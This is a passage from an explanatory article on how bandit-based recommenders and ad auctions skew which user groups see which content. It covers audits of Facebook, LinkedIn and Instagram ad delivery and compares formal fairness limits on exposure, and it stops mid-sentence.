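# Fairness constraints on personalized content selection and what they cost in relevance and revenue

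## What is personalized content selection, and what would it mean to constrain it?

Personalized content selection is the automatic choice of what each visitor to a website or app sees, based on what the operator knows about that visitor. It determines which story leads a news page, which posts fill a social feed, which podcasts appear on a streaming service's home screen, and which advertisement appears beside them. Operators usually select for relevance, meaning a user's expected response to an item, and usually measure that response by clicks.

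A user group is a set of people who share a trait such as gender, race, age or political leaning. A content group is a set of items of one kind, such as ads for high-paid jobs or conservative news. Exposure is how often the members of a user group see items from a content group. Skew is a difference in exposure between user groups, whatever its cause, such as men seeing ads for high-paid jobs twice as often as women do. Constraining personalized selection means capping the skew and letting the system optimize for relevance within that cap.

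### One page view

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the process for the front page of Yahoo. Human editors kept a small pool of articles, and software picked one of them for the most prominent spot on the page.

When a user opens the page, the system retrieves a description of her. Yahoo's description held her gender, one of ten age brackets, her location, and about 1,000 yes-or-no categories summarizing what she had read on Yahoo's sites. The researchers reduced this to a few numbers measuring how close she was to each of five clusters of users with similar tastes. For every article in the pool, the system then estimates the probability that she will click on it. It features one article, usually the one with the highest estimate, and records a 1 if she clicks and a 0 if she does not. It then updates its estimate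 of how that article does with users like her before the next user arrives.

The system has no data on how a user would have responded to articles it did not show her. All its data about an item comes from showing that item to someone.

### Learning from clicks

Computer scientists call a method for this kind of problem a bandit algorithm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. Each machine is an arm, and each pull brings a reward and some information about only that machine. On a news site, the arms are articles and the reward is a click. A contextual bandit also gets a description of the user before it chooses, so it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an item to each kind of user.

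The machine with the best record so far may not be the best one, so the gambler must choose between exploiting, which means playing the current favorite, and exploring, which means trying another machine to learn about it. The simplest algorithm explores by showing a random item on a small fixed fraction of page views, and exploits on the rest. More refined algorithms add a margin for uncertainty to each item's estimate and pick the item with the highest total, which gives a little-tried item more chances until there is enough data to rule it out.

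Regret measures how well an algorithm handles this. It is the reward the system misses by not knowing the best policy from the start. If the best policy would have earned 1,000 clicks and the system earned 940, its regret is 60 clicks. Exploration adds to regret early on and reduces it later. With a good algorithm, total regret grows much more slowly than the number of page views, so the loss per view shrinks toward zero.

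Li and colleagues tested several algorithms on about 36 million logged events from one week in May 2009, in which Yahoo had picked the featured article at random. The best algorithm that used the description of the user got 12.5% more clicks than a simple one that ignored it. The most popular article in hindsight, shown to everyone, may be a better benchmark. It got 1.615 times the clicks of random selection, compared with 1.795 times for the best personalized algorithm, so giving up personalization altogether would have reduced clicks on that page by about a tenth. This estimate comes from one panel on one site, where editors had already filtered the pool of articles.

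Companies still run systems of this type. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes bandits that order the modules of a shopping page. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spotify has used one since March 2025 to set the mix of music and podcasts on each user's home page. The bandit's inputs include demographics, past listening, device and time of day, and it explores 1.5% of the time. Each arm is a whole mix, so the system directly sets how much exposure each content group gets from each user. In a live test, podcast recommendations led to a stream at a rate 36.6% higher than under a method that copied the user's last 90 days of listening.

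Real systems differ from the textbook loop in at least two ways. First, large systems usually update in batches every few hours instead of after each click, according to *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026). Second, many recommenders are not bandits. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) notes that the more common designs are neural networks that learn from past data without exploration, and that these can get stuck on a poor policy. Such a system still ranks items by predicted response, so most of what follows applies to it too. But it may never correct a mistaken estimate, because it never shows the item that would correct it.

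### Why maximizing clicks concentrates exposure

Suppose a site has one ad slot, two content groups and two user groups of equal size. The click rates below are invented.

| | Ad for a high-paid job | Ad for a low-paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Women | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Men and women differ by one percentage point in how often they click on the high-paid ad, and they do not differ at all on the other. Let *p* be the probability that the system shows the high-paid ad. The expected click rate among men is

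0.050*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*) = 0.045 + 0.005*p*,

which rises with *p*, so the best choice is *p* = 1. Among women it is

0.040*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*) = 0.045 − 0.005*p*,

which falls with *p*, so the best choice is *p* = 0. Every man sees the high-paid ad and no woman does.

The size of the gap doesn't affect the allocation, because the expected click rate is linear in *p* and, unless the slope is zero, has its maximum at one end. A gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would give the same allocation as a gap of ten points. If the system instead showed each ad in proportion to its click rate, men would see the high-paid ad 53% of the time and women 47%, a skew of about six points rather than the 100 points that maximization produces.

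Learning slows this down, though not by much. To distinguish the half-point difference between the two ads from chance (at two standard errors, say), the system needs to show each ad roughly 14,500 times to each user group. A random slice of Yahoo's traffic alone produced 4.7 million events in one day. The regret is also small, since showing the worse ad 14,500 times loses about 72 clicks. After that, women see the high-paid ad only in the fraction of page views used for exploration.

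*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in a simulation of two standard bandit algorithms on a problem with 14 arms. After 2,000 rounds, many arms already had less exposure than their merit would justify. After 2,000,000 rounds, virtually all exposure went to a single arm, although another was only slightly worse. The test used biology data and involved no user groups, so it confirms the mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect on any real website.

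In practice, the outcome is likely to be milder than all-or-nothing, partly because real systems use much more information about people than their gender. Some women will have a history that predicts interest in the high-paid ad, and they will see it. The exposure of women as a group is then an average over many all-or-nothing choices, which can still greatly exaggerate the underlying difference in taste.

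A second reason is that many pages show a list. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, gave the example of a viewer who watches romance 70% of the time and action 30%. A system that maximizes accuracy might show this viewer only romance. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that this outcome depends on how the list is scored. If the score adds up the expected value of every film, each romance scores higher than each action film, so the list is all romance. But a person watches one film in an evening, so a tenth romance adds little, while a first action film covers the evenings when the viewer wants action. In their simplest version, a list with *a* romances and *b* action films is worth about 0.7 log *a* + 0.3 log *b* (up to a constant factor), and the best split is exactly 70 to 30. Other assumptions about how the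 value of films varies give other splits, some of them more lopsided than the viewer's taste.

Many recommenders produce such a mix through calibration, which rearranges the finished list to match the user's past consumption. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, describes this step and notes that it loses some accuracy. Calibration would reduce the skew in a feed to roughly the real difference in habits, but it would also reproduce any skew already in those habits. Spotify's historical data, for instance, leaned heavily toward music. Neither argument helps when there is only one slot to fill, as with a single ad.

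### Feeds and ad auctions

In a ranking feed, the platform scores candidate items by predicted response, and nobody pays for placement. One example is the ranking code that the social network X released in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that a model predicts the probability of 15 actions for each candidate post, including liking, replying, lingering on the post, and muting or blocking its author. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. The reward here includes more than clicks, but the loop works the same way.

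Users benefit from a relevant feed because they see more of what interests them. The platform benefits because interested users stay, and it can sell their attention. It is unclear how far these benefits coincide, since a click is a short-term signal. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that the reward they use at Spotify is also short-term, and they leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

In an ad auction, advertisers choose an audience and bid to show their ads to users in it. Instagram then gives each competing ad a "total value score" based on the bid, the estimated probability that the user will act on the ad, and a measure of the ad's quality, and the ad with the highest score wins. Suppose one advertiser offers $1.00 per click and the user would click with probability 5%, while a second offers $1.50 at 4%. Leaving quality aside, the first ad is worth 5 cents per showing and the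 second 6 cents, so the second wins even though the user is less likely to click on it. In Slivkins's textbook version, the reward for showing an ad is the money the advertiser pays, while the reward for showing an article is the click.

Relevance in an auction can therefore benefit three parties. The advertiser reaches people who are likely to respond, the platform (or the site that hosts the ad) collects more for each slot, and the user sees fewer pointless ads. Google says in *About the Display Network ad auction* that all three benefit. It is describing its own auction, but the claim is not unreasonable. A limit on a feed reduces relevance, while a limit on an auction reduces revenue and interferes with what advertisers have bid for.

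### The problem

The task is to choose what each person sees to maximize relevance or revenue, while limiting how much exposure to each content group can differ between user groups.

In the job-ad example, suppose a rule requires the high-paid ad to fill between 25% and 75% of the showings to each user group. The system goes to the limits, giving the ad 75% of showings to men and 25% of showings to women. Over 1,000 page views by men and 1,000 by women, expected clicks fall from 95 to 92.5. That 2.6% loss is the price of fairness, the share of the best attainable relevance or revenue that is lost because of the limits. Regret is a different loss, which comes from ignorance and fades as the system learns, whereas the price of fairness lasts as long as the limits do. If the rule required equal exposure, clicks would fall to 90, a loss of 5.3%, whatever the common level. The level only affects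 how the loss is divided, since the lost clicks are all women's if everyone sees the high-paid ad and all men's if nobody does.

*Fair Personalization* (Celis and Vishnoi, 2017) appears to be the first paper to state this problem formally for systems that learn as they go. In its model, a user of a known type arrives at each step, and the system draws one item from a probability distribution for that type and observes a reward for that item only. The items fall into content groups, and for every user type, at every step, the total probability of each group must stay between a lower and an upper bound. Whoever applies the method chooses the bounds. Because the bounds apply to groups rather than single items, the system can still show two people different conservative articles, or different high-paid jobs, according to their tastes.

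Celis and Vishnoi say their work is new to the best of their knowledge, but its elements had appeared in earlier research. Some researchers had defined fairness between groups of people for decisions a system makes after it has finished learning. Such a definition would constrain the final policy but not what users saw during learning. Others had studied fairness during learning, but toward the arms. They allowed an algorithm to favor one arm over another only with reasonable confidence that it was better. That rule suits cases where the arms are people, such as job applicants, but it does not prevent skew, since an algorithm can follow it and still settle on one content group for men and another for women.

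*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018), the longer version of the work, calls the convergence of bandits on the best item for each kind of user the "root cause of bias". This seems too strong. Convergence turns a small difference in click rates into a large difference in exposure, but only after the system has found a difference or mistaken noise for one.

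## Why do groups see different content when nobody intends it?

The differences that a bandit algorithm amplifies can arise in three ways. Other advertisers may bid more for one user group than for another. The platform may predict, before anyone has responded, that an item suits one group better. Or the groups may actually respond at different rates. These causes overlap, and separating them takes careful experiments. Most of these experiments use ads because anyone can buy an ad and the platform reports who saw it.

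The first studies found that groups saw different ads but could not explain why. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, looked up 2,184 racially associated names on two websites that carried Google ads. On the site with more ads, a name given mostly to Black babies was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. These ads appeared whether or not the advertiser had such a record on file. Sweeney left open whether the advertiser, Google or society was responsible. Two years later, Datta, Tschantz and Datta found that Google accounts with a female profile saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. They could not determine the cause because they could see little of what advertisers and Google were doing.

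### Competition for the same audience

To look for a cause, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad said "Information about STEM careers" and was targeted at both men and women. The website initially bid at most 20 cents per click, then raised the limit in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

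An impression is one showing of an ad, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. Men received about 28% more impressions than women. The last column of the table comes from the platform's suggested bids for advertisers, which Lambrecht and Tucker collected separately.

| Age | Extra impressions for men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
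| 18–24 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 3 cents |
| 55–64 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% | 8 cents (55 and over) |
| 65+ | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 8 cents (55 and over) |

In every age group, women were more likely than men to click, so a system that maximized only clicks should have favored them. Women were also not hard to reach, since they use Facebook more actively than men do. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had learned local prejudice, but the gap in reach did not vary with a country's female employment, girls' schooling, legal equality or wealth.

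The remaining explanation was price. Averaged over the campaigns, women clicked 0.167% of the time and men 0.131%. At a bid of 20 cents per click, a thousand impressions were therefore worth about 33 cents for women and 26 cents for men. If Facebook's own estimates were close to these rates, the ad had a higher score in auctions for women but still lost more of them, so rival bids must have been more than about a quarter higher for women than for men. Advertisers might bid more for women because women buy more. In data from an online retailer, young women who clicked on an ad were more likely than young men to put the product in their cart.

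The size of the skew does not closely track the difference in price, though. At ages 45–54, advertising to women cost only 3 cents more, yet men got 37% more impressions. Lambrecht and Tucker reached the price explanation mostly by ruling out others, and they did not vary the price themselves. They also found a skew toward men on other platforms. Google's ad network delivered 38,000 impressions to men and 26,817 to women, although women clicked far more often, and Twitter delivered 66,243 to men and 52,363 to women. Instagram delivered 9,595 to men and 1,560 to women, but men clicked about twice as often as women there, so price may be only part of the explanation.

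Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran one ad on Facebook, varying only its daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. One would expect this if women cost more to reach, because a small budget wins mainly the cheap auctions.

An advertiser who notices this could run separate ads for men and women and pay more to reach women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because U.S. law prohibits employment ads aimed at only one gender. A retailer may target women, so it can outbid an employer that cannot lawfully do the same. Publishing the algorithm's code would not have exposed the problem. According to Lambrecht and Tucker, a regulator reading it would probably have found a program that keeps advertisers'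 costs down.

### Predicted relevance

To see whether the platform itself treats ads differently, Ali and colleagues ran several ads at the same time with the same budget, target audience, bidding strategy and objective, varying only the text, picture and link. The advertiser's targeting, who happened to be online, and how much rivals were bidding for each group affected all the ads equally, so they cannot explain differences in who saw each ad.

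If two paired ads each reach an audience that is 60% male, the auditor draws no conclusion, since men may have been cheaper or more active that day. If one reaches 60% men and the other 40%, the platform has distinguished between the ads. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of men in the two audiences, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people reached, and *s* the share of men in both audiences combined. The test statistic is

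*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

and a value above roughly 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 1,500 people per ad and audiences near an even split, the smallest gap that passes is about 3.6 percentage points.

Facebook reports the gender and location of an ad's viewers but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. North Carolina's public voter rolls give each voter's name, address and self-reported race. From these, the researchers uploaded a list of white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas, and Facebook matched the list to its users. They then counted an impression in Charlotte as a Black viewer and one in Raleigh as a white viewer. For housing ads, they also ran the reverse list, with Black voters from Raleigh and white voters from Charlotte, so that a regional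 preference for cheap houses would not be mistaken for a racial one. About 10% of impressions were outside these areas, perhaps because people had moved or were traveling, and the researchers could not classify those viewers.

The team advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, for 24 hours. The audience for lumber ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. For housing ads, it ranged from about 51% Black for cheap houses to about 73% Black for luxury rentals. These were the researchers' own ads, so the numbers do not describe job or housing ads in general. Still, Facebook probably treated other ads this way too.

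Ali and colleagues suspected that this kind of skew arose because Facebook classified an ad's picture before anyone had reacted to it, rather than from early feedback, where a few men click on the lumber ad and the system then shows it to more men. They took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data was still in the file. Among all U.S. users, the ads with invisible "male" pictures had audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those with invisible "female" pictures. The visible versions had much the same results. Since viewers could not see the pictures, the difference must have come from automated classification of the image. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The gender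 makeup of the two audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

Running the ads side by side does not entirely remove the effects of competition. If the platform rated one ad as less relevant to everyone, that ad would enter every auction with a lower score and lose most often where competition is strongest, which on this evidence is among women. Its audience would become more male even though the system had made no prediction about gender. The budget test suggests that such effects shift the audience by perhaps ten percentage points, too little to produce a 90% male audience for one job and an 85% female audience for another.

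### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified to work as lumberjacks. This might also be a legal defense, because U.S. law lets employers prefer applicants with qualifications that a job truly requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by pairing jobs that need the same skills at employers with different workforces. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart takes about the same ability, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweler.

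Each pair of job ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with neutral text and pictures. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforce. For example, relatively more men saw the Domino's ad and relatively more women saw the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant skew, and it barely crossed the threshold.

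LinkedIn's skew was clearly smaller than Facebook's, but it is harder to say whether it was zero. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers again inferred it from location, targeting men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half. LinkedIn also hides counties where an ad reached two people or fewer, which removed 31–43% of impressions in the runs the researchers described in detail. One Domino's ad was left with 474 impressions of known gender, 49% of them to women, and the Instacart ad paired with it had 426, 54% to women. That five-point gap is in the same direction as Facebook's, but with so few impressions the test would not detect a gap under about 6.5 points.

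### Differences in response

Predictions have to come from somewhere, and an obvious source is a real difference in how the groups have behaved before.

Imana and colleagues could estimate how much this matters because Facebook lets advertisers choose an objective. Under the conversion objective, Facebook looks for people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying. Under the reach objective, it tries to show the ad to as many people as possible, so differences in response should matter less. Switching from conversion to reach narrowed the gender gap for all three kinds of job, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew.

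A later experiment by Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, showed how a platform can turn a difference in response into a larger difference in exposure. They advertised wedding photographers on Instagram using six pairs of photographs that differed mainly in the skin tone of the people shown. Each pair ran in a full version and a close-up version that made the skin more prominent. About 34,000 people saw the ads. They liked the full photographs at nearly the same rate for lighter skin (18.4%) and darker skin (18.3%), but they liked the close-ups 30.8% of the time for lighter skin and 24.1% for darker skin.

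Meta offers advertisers a tool that moves a shared budget toward the ads that do best. With the tool off, photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people each got about $124. With it on, the split was $159 to $90, or 64% to 36%, although the like rates over all photographs in the main experiment had been only 23.1% and 20.7%. The tool enlarged the gap, as click maximization did in the invented job-ad example, but it was far from giving one group the whole budget.

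The experiment varied the people shown in the ads, so it measured how much exposure each kind of content got, not how exposure differed between user groups. It also did not fully separate users' tastes from Meta's choices, because Meta showed the versions to different people. Women made up 39% of the viewers of the lighter-skinned close-ups and 53% of the viewers of the darker-skinned ones. Adjusting for viewers' age and gender reduced the estimated penalty for darker skin from 6.4 percentage points to 5.6, but the analysis could not adjust for race or other traits that advertisers cannot see. The budget tool also gave more money to the full photographs than to the close-ups, even though people liked the close-ups more, and Sehgal and Svirsky could not explain why.

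### How far an audit can identify the cause

It is often hard to tell whether a prediction reflects what people want now or a pattern left over from the past. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) faced this problem in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, where they paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public ones. For-profit colleges in the United States have historically recruited Black students heavily, and some leave their graduates with high debts and low earnings. The researchers chose colleges that teach online and admit about half or more of their applicants, and targeted each pair of ads at equal numbers of Black and white voters. Meta's balancing system for housing, job and credit ads does not cover education ads.

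With neutral pictures, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. For Strayer University (79% Black) and Colorado State University (7% Black), the gap was 7 percentage points in one of these runs and 11 points in a run with pictures from the colleges' own ads. Those pictures showed a Black face for Strayer and a white one for Colorado State. The researchers also tested three colleges whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. For one of them, DeVry University, the ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college paired with it.

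The audit shows that Meta's system treated the two ads differently, but not whether its predictions about users were accurate. Black users may in fact be more likely to click on the Strayer ad, since more of them may know the school's name or have relatives who studied there. Imana and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and targeting a large random sample. It's also possible that the system overgeneralized from past campaigns.

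Click data would be of limited help. An auditor can compare click rates by race, using location as a proxy, but only among the people the platform showed the ad to because it expected them to respond. There is little data on anyone else. To settle the question, someone would have to show the ads to a random part of the audience or compare the platform's predicted scores with the results, and outside auditors can do neither.

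Researchers also know little about how common any of this is. Buying ads is expensive, and the 2021 audit cost close to $5,000 to cover three pairs of jobs. The racial measurements also depend heavily on voters in one state who are registered as Black or white.

### Why hiding the trait does not work

A natural remedy is to stop the system from using gender or race. Facebook tried something close to this after the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued it in 2018. The dispute partly concerned Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its current customers, and finds other users who resemble them. Under the settlement, Facebook built a version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences. It ignores age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code.

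*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary Lookalike audiences with the version without gender by giving both the same deliberately unbalanced lists. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people an ad reached through the Lookalike audience and 91.2% through the version without gender. Results for age were similar.

Facebook does not report race or politics, so the researchers used a different measurement for these. They built an audience from 10,000 North Carolina voters of one race or political group. Then, for each group, they checked what share of a much larger list of its voters ended up in that audience.

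| Voters on the original list | Lookalike: same group included | Lookalike: other group included | Special Ad: same group included | Special Ad: other group included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.0% | 16.0% | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | 42.0% | 16.9% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | 51.6% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | 50.0% | 28.1% | 47.0% | 25.0% |

When the people on the original list were Black, Black voters were 3.8 times as likely as white voters to be included in the ordinary version and 5.1 times as likely in the Special Ad version, which had the fields removed. None of the four ratios fell when the fields were removed. A repeat with 20 separate lists for each race found slightly less skew in the Special Ad version. Together, these results suggest that removing the fields changed little. Most members of these audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race and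 politics are unknown.

Many other facts about a person together carry the same information as their gender. Suppose a population is half men and half women, and ten habits are each 1.5 times as common among men but otherwise unrelated. No single habit reveals much about a person's gender, but someone with all ten is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to be a man as a woman. A system with hundreds of such facts doesn't need a gender field or any programming to work out gender. It only has to look for people who resemble those on the list.

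Sapiezynski and colleagues built a Special Ad audience from Facebook's own employees, whom they identified by their company email addresses. A job ad sent to this audience reached 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer who chose the tool to avoid discriminating would have had no warning of this skew. In August 2019, the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule under which a company could defend its model partly by showing that the inputs included no close substitutes for protected traits. The results suggest that such a defense would excuse a good deal of skew, because several facts that are each a weak substitute for a protected trait can together be a strong one.

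Even a perfectly balanced list would not have ensured that men and women saw the same ads. When the researchers advertised different jobs to the audience built from random phone numbers, 72% of the people who saw the supermarket ad were women and 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence ad were men, because Facebook still decided who within the audience saw each ad. Removing gender from the data would also do little about competition between advertisers. Retailers want people who are likely to buy, so they would presumably keep outbidding the STEM website for many of the same women, even without knowing their gender.

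## What exactly should be balanced?

Removing gender or race from a system's inputs leaves most of the skew, so a limit has to apply to who sees what. It can apply to what each user sees or to who sees each ad, and to every individual or only to group averages. It can cover all users or only those who would respond. A platform can meet one of these limits exactly and miss another by a wide margin.

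### What each user sees, or who sees each ad

The exposure limits of Celis and colleagues apply to each user's mix of content. Let *p*(*G* | *s*) be the probability that a user of type *s* sees an item from content group *G* on a page view, where the type is whatever the system knows about the user. The limit is

ℓ ≤ *p*(*G* | *s*) ≤ *u*

for every content group, every type of user and every page view. Each content group can have its own ℓ and *u*.

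Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, limit each ad's mix of viewers instead. Let *q*(*U*) be the probability that a page view comes from user group *U* and that the ad wins it. The limit is

ℓ ≤ *q*(*U*) / (sum of *q* over all user groups) ≤ *u*,

where the fraction is the share of the ad's impressions that go to group *U*.

A platform can meet either limit while violating the other. In the hypothetical examples below, the mix limit requires an ad for a high-paying job to fill 25–75% of each user group's page views, and the audience limit requires women to receive 40–60% of the ad's impressions.

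| Page views | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Women's share of impressions | Mix limit | Audience limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by men, 1,000 by women | 750 | 250 | 25% | holds | fails |
| 1,000 by men, 1,000 by women | 20 | 20 | 50% | fails | holds |
| 1,500 by men, 500 by women | 750 | 250 | 25% | holds | fails |

In the first case, men see the ad three times as often as women do. In the second, the audience is perfectly balanced, but hardly anyone sees the ad. In the third, men and women both see the ad on half of their page views, so there is no skew, and the audience is three-quarters male because the site's traffic is.

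An audience limit therefore needs to account for who visits the site. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, define two limits that an advertiser could meet through its own bidding. One caps the difference between the number of impressions to men and to women at a fixed number *K*, whatever the makeup of the traffic. The other follows the four-fifths rule from U.S. employment regulations, which requires the ratio of women's job offer rate to men's to lie between 4/5 and 5/4. For ads, Nasr and Tschantz compare the fraction of women's page views that the ad wins with the fraction of men's, with a small allowance for the first few impressions.

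If women account for 30% of page views, the four-fifths version requires them to receive between 25.5% and 34.9% of the ad's impressions. Equal counts would require about 50%, so the ad would have to win women's page views at 2.3 times the rate of men's.

An audience limit seems more natural for job, housing and credit ads, because it can apply to those ads alone while a clothing retailer goes on targeting women. It also covers each ad separately, which a mix limit does not. If a site counts engineering managers and head nurses as high-paid jobs, it can show the first ad only to men and the second only to women and still meet a mix limit on high-paid jobs exactly. A mix limit is a better fit for a news feed, where the concern is that a reader sees only one side.

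### Fixed bounds, or a share of the average

Limiting the mix of content means choosing bounds for every content group, and it is hard to say how the bounds for fashion should compare with those for world news. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and adds that a fixed lower bound can force everyone to see content that nobody wants. It proposes instead that each user's probability of seeing a content group be at least γ times the average over all users, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 there is no limit, and at γ = 1 everyone sees the same mix. If nobody sees a content group, its minimum is zero.

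Borgs and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, under which no user's mix may differ from the average by more than a fixed amount. They showed that this rule can put the whole burden on a minority. Suppose 80% of users want only content A, 20% want only content B, and the permitted difference is 20 percentage points. The average is already close to what the majority wants, so the majority can still see only A. If minority users see B with probability *b*, the average for B is 0.2*b*. The rule then requires *b* − 0.2*b* ≤ 0.2, so *b* can be at most 25%. Showing the majority one percentage point more of B would let the minority see one point more of it too, but the majority is four times as large, so a system that maximizes total relevance never does this.

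With the floor at γ = 0.5, the best policy shows majority users B 10% of the time and minority users A 40% of the time. Total relevance is 84% of the maximum with the floor and 85% with the simpler rule. But with the floor, minority users get what they want 60% of the time instead of 25%, and majority users 90% instead of 100%.

This protection disappears if γ is too high. In this example, when γ is above 0.625, the best policy is to show everyone only A, which satisfies the floor because the average for B is then zero. Borgs and colleagues show that their rule protects minorities for any γ up to 0.5. A regulator who wanted nearly identical feeds would need a different rule or fixed bounds.

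### Every person, or only the average

The limits so far apply to each user or each type of user. A weaker version applies only to the average of a user group:

ℓ ≤ average of *p*(*G* | *s*) over all members of user group *U* ≤ *u*.

If every member of a group is within the bounds, the group's average is too, but the average can be within the bounds even when individual members are not. If half the women on a site always see the high-paid ad and the other half never do, women's average exposure is 50%, but every woman is outside limits of 25% and 75%.

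*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) shows how fairness constraints at different levels relate. It defines six measures, each based on the squared difference between actual and ideal exposure. The measures differ in whether they treat users singly, in groups or all together, and items singly or in groups. In the paper's example, two men and two women use a job site with two high-paid and two low-paid jobs. All four jobs suit all four people, so ideally each person would see each job a quarter of the time.

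One hypothetical system shows one man and one woman only high-paid jobs, and the other man and woman only low-paid jobs. Men and women get identical exposure as groups, but no individual sees a balanced mix. The reverse can also happen, when everyone sees one high-paid and one low-paid job but the men see a different pair of jobs from the women.

A system that gives every person the ideal exposure to every item scores perfectly on all six measures, but one that balances only user groups against content groups may score badly on the finer measures, because individual errors cancel out in the group averages. To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues tested 15 recommenders, each at seven levels of randomness, on film ratings from 6,040 users. They found that a recommender's ranking on the measure for individual users and films was only weakly related to its ranking on the other five.

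The right version depends on the harm. If the concern is that women as a group miss out on job ads, an average is enough, and the system can show the ads to the women most likely to respond. But if the concern is that some readers never see an opposing view, an average over readers may hide them.

A limit on probabilities also doesn't guarantee what people see. With a floor of 25%, a user who opens the page ten times can still have a 5.6% chance of never seeing the content. An auditor may have only a record of what appeared on people's screens, so Borgs and colleagues also analyze a version in which the platform pays a penalty at the end of the period, based on that record. The auditor must then decide whether to count impressions or people, and the two counts can give different answers.

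### Equal exposure, equal opportunity or equal click rates

None of these limits depends on whether a user wants the content. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) compares them with rules that do.

| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Formula for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that sees the ad | P(sees ad) |
| Equality of opportunity | Share that sees the ad among those who would click | P(sees ad, given would click) |
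| Predictive parity | Click rate among those who see the ad | P(would click, given sees ad) |

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women visit a site. The system uses their histories to sort them into three classes with click probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero. The 20% class contains 200 men and 100 women, the 5% class contains 200 of each, and everyone else is in the zero class. If everyone saw the ad, 50 men and 30 women would click on it on average. The system shows the ad to the 200 men in the top class, which reaches 80% of the men who would click. The table gives the number of women who must see the ad under each rule, if the system starts with those most likely to click.

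| Rule | Women who see the ad | Exposure (men / women) | Would-be clickers reached (men / women) | Click rate (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 100 | 20% / 10% | 80% / 67% | 20% / 20% |
| Equality of opportunity | 180 | 20% / 18% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 13.3% |
| Statistical parity | 200 | 20% / 20% | 80% / 83% | 20% / 12.5% |

No row satisfies more than one rule. Predictive parity would also hold if only one woman in the top class saw the ad, since her chance of clicking is also 20%, so the rule alone is weak protection against exclusion. It can also lead to odd choices. Baumann and colleagues note that when the required click rate is below a group's overall rate, the platform's best strategy under this rule is to show the ad to the members of that group who are least likely to click.

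The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. In any user group,

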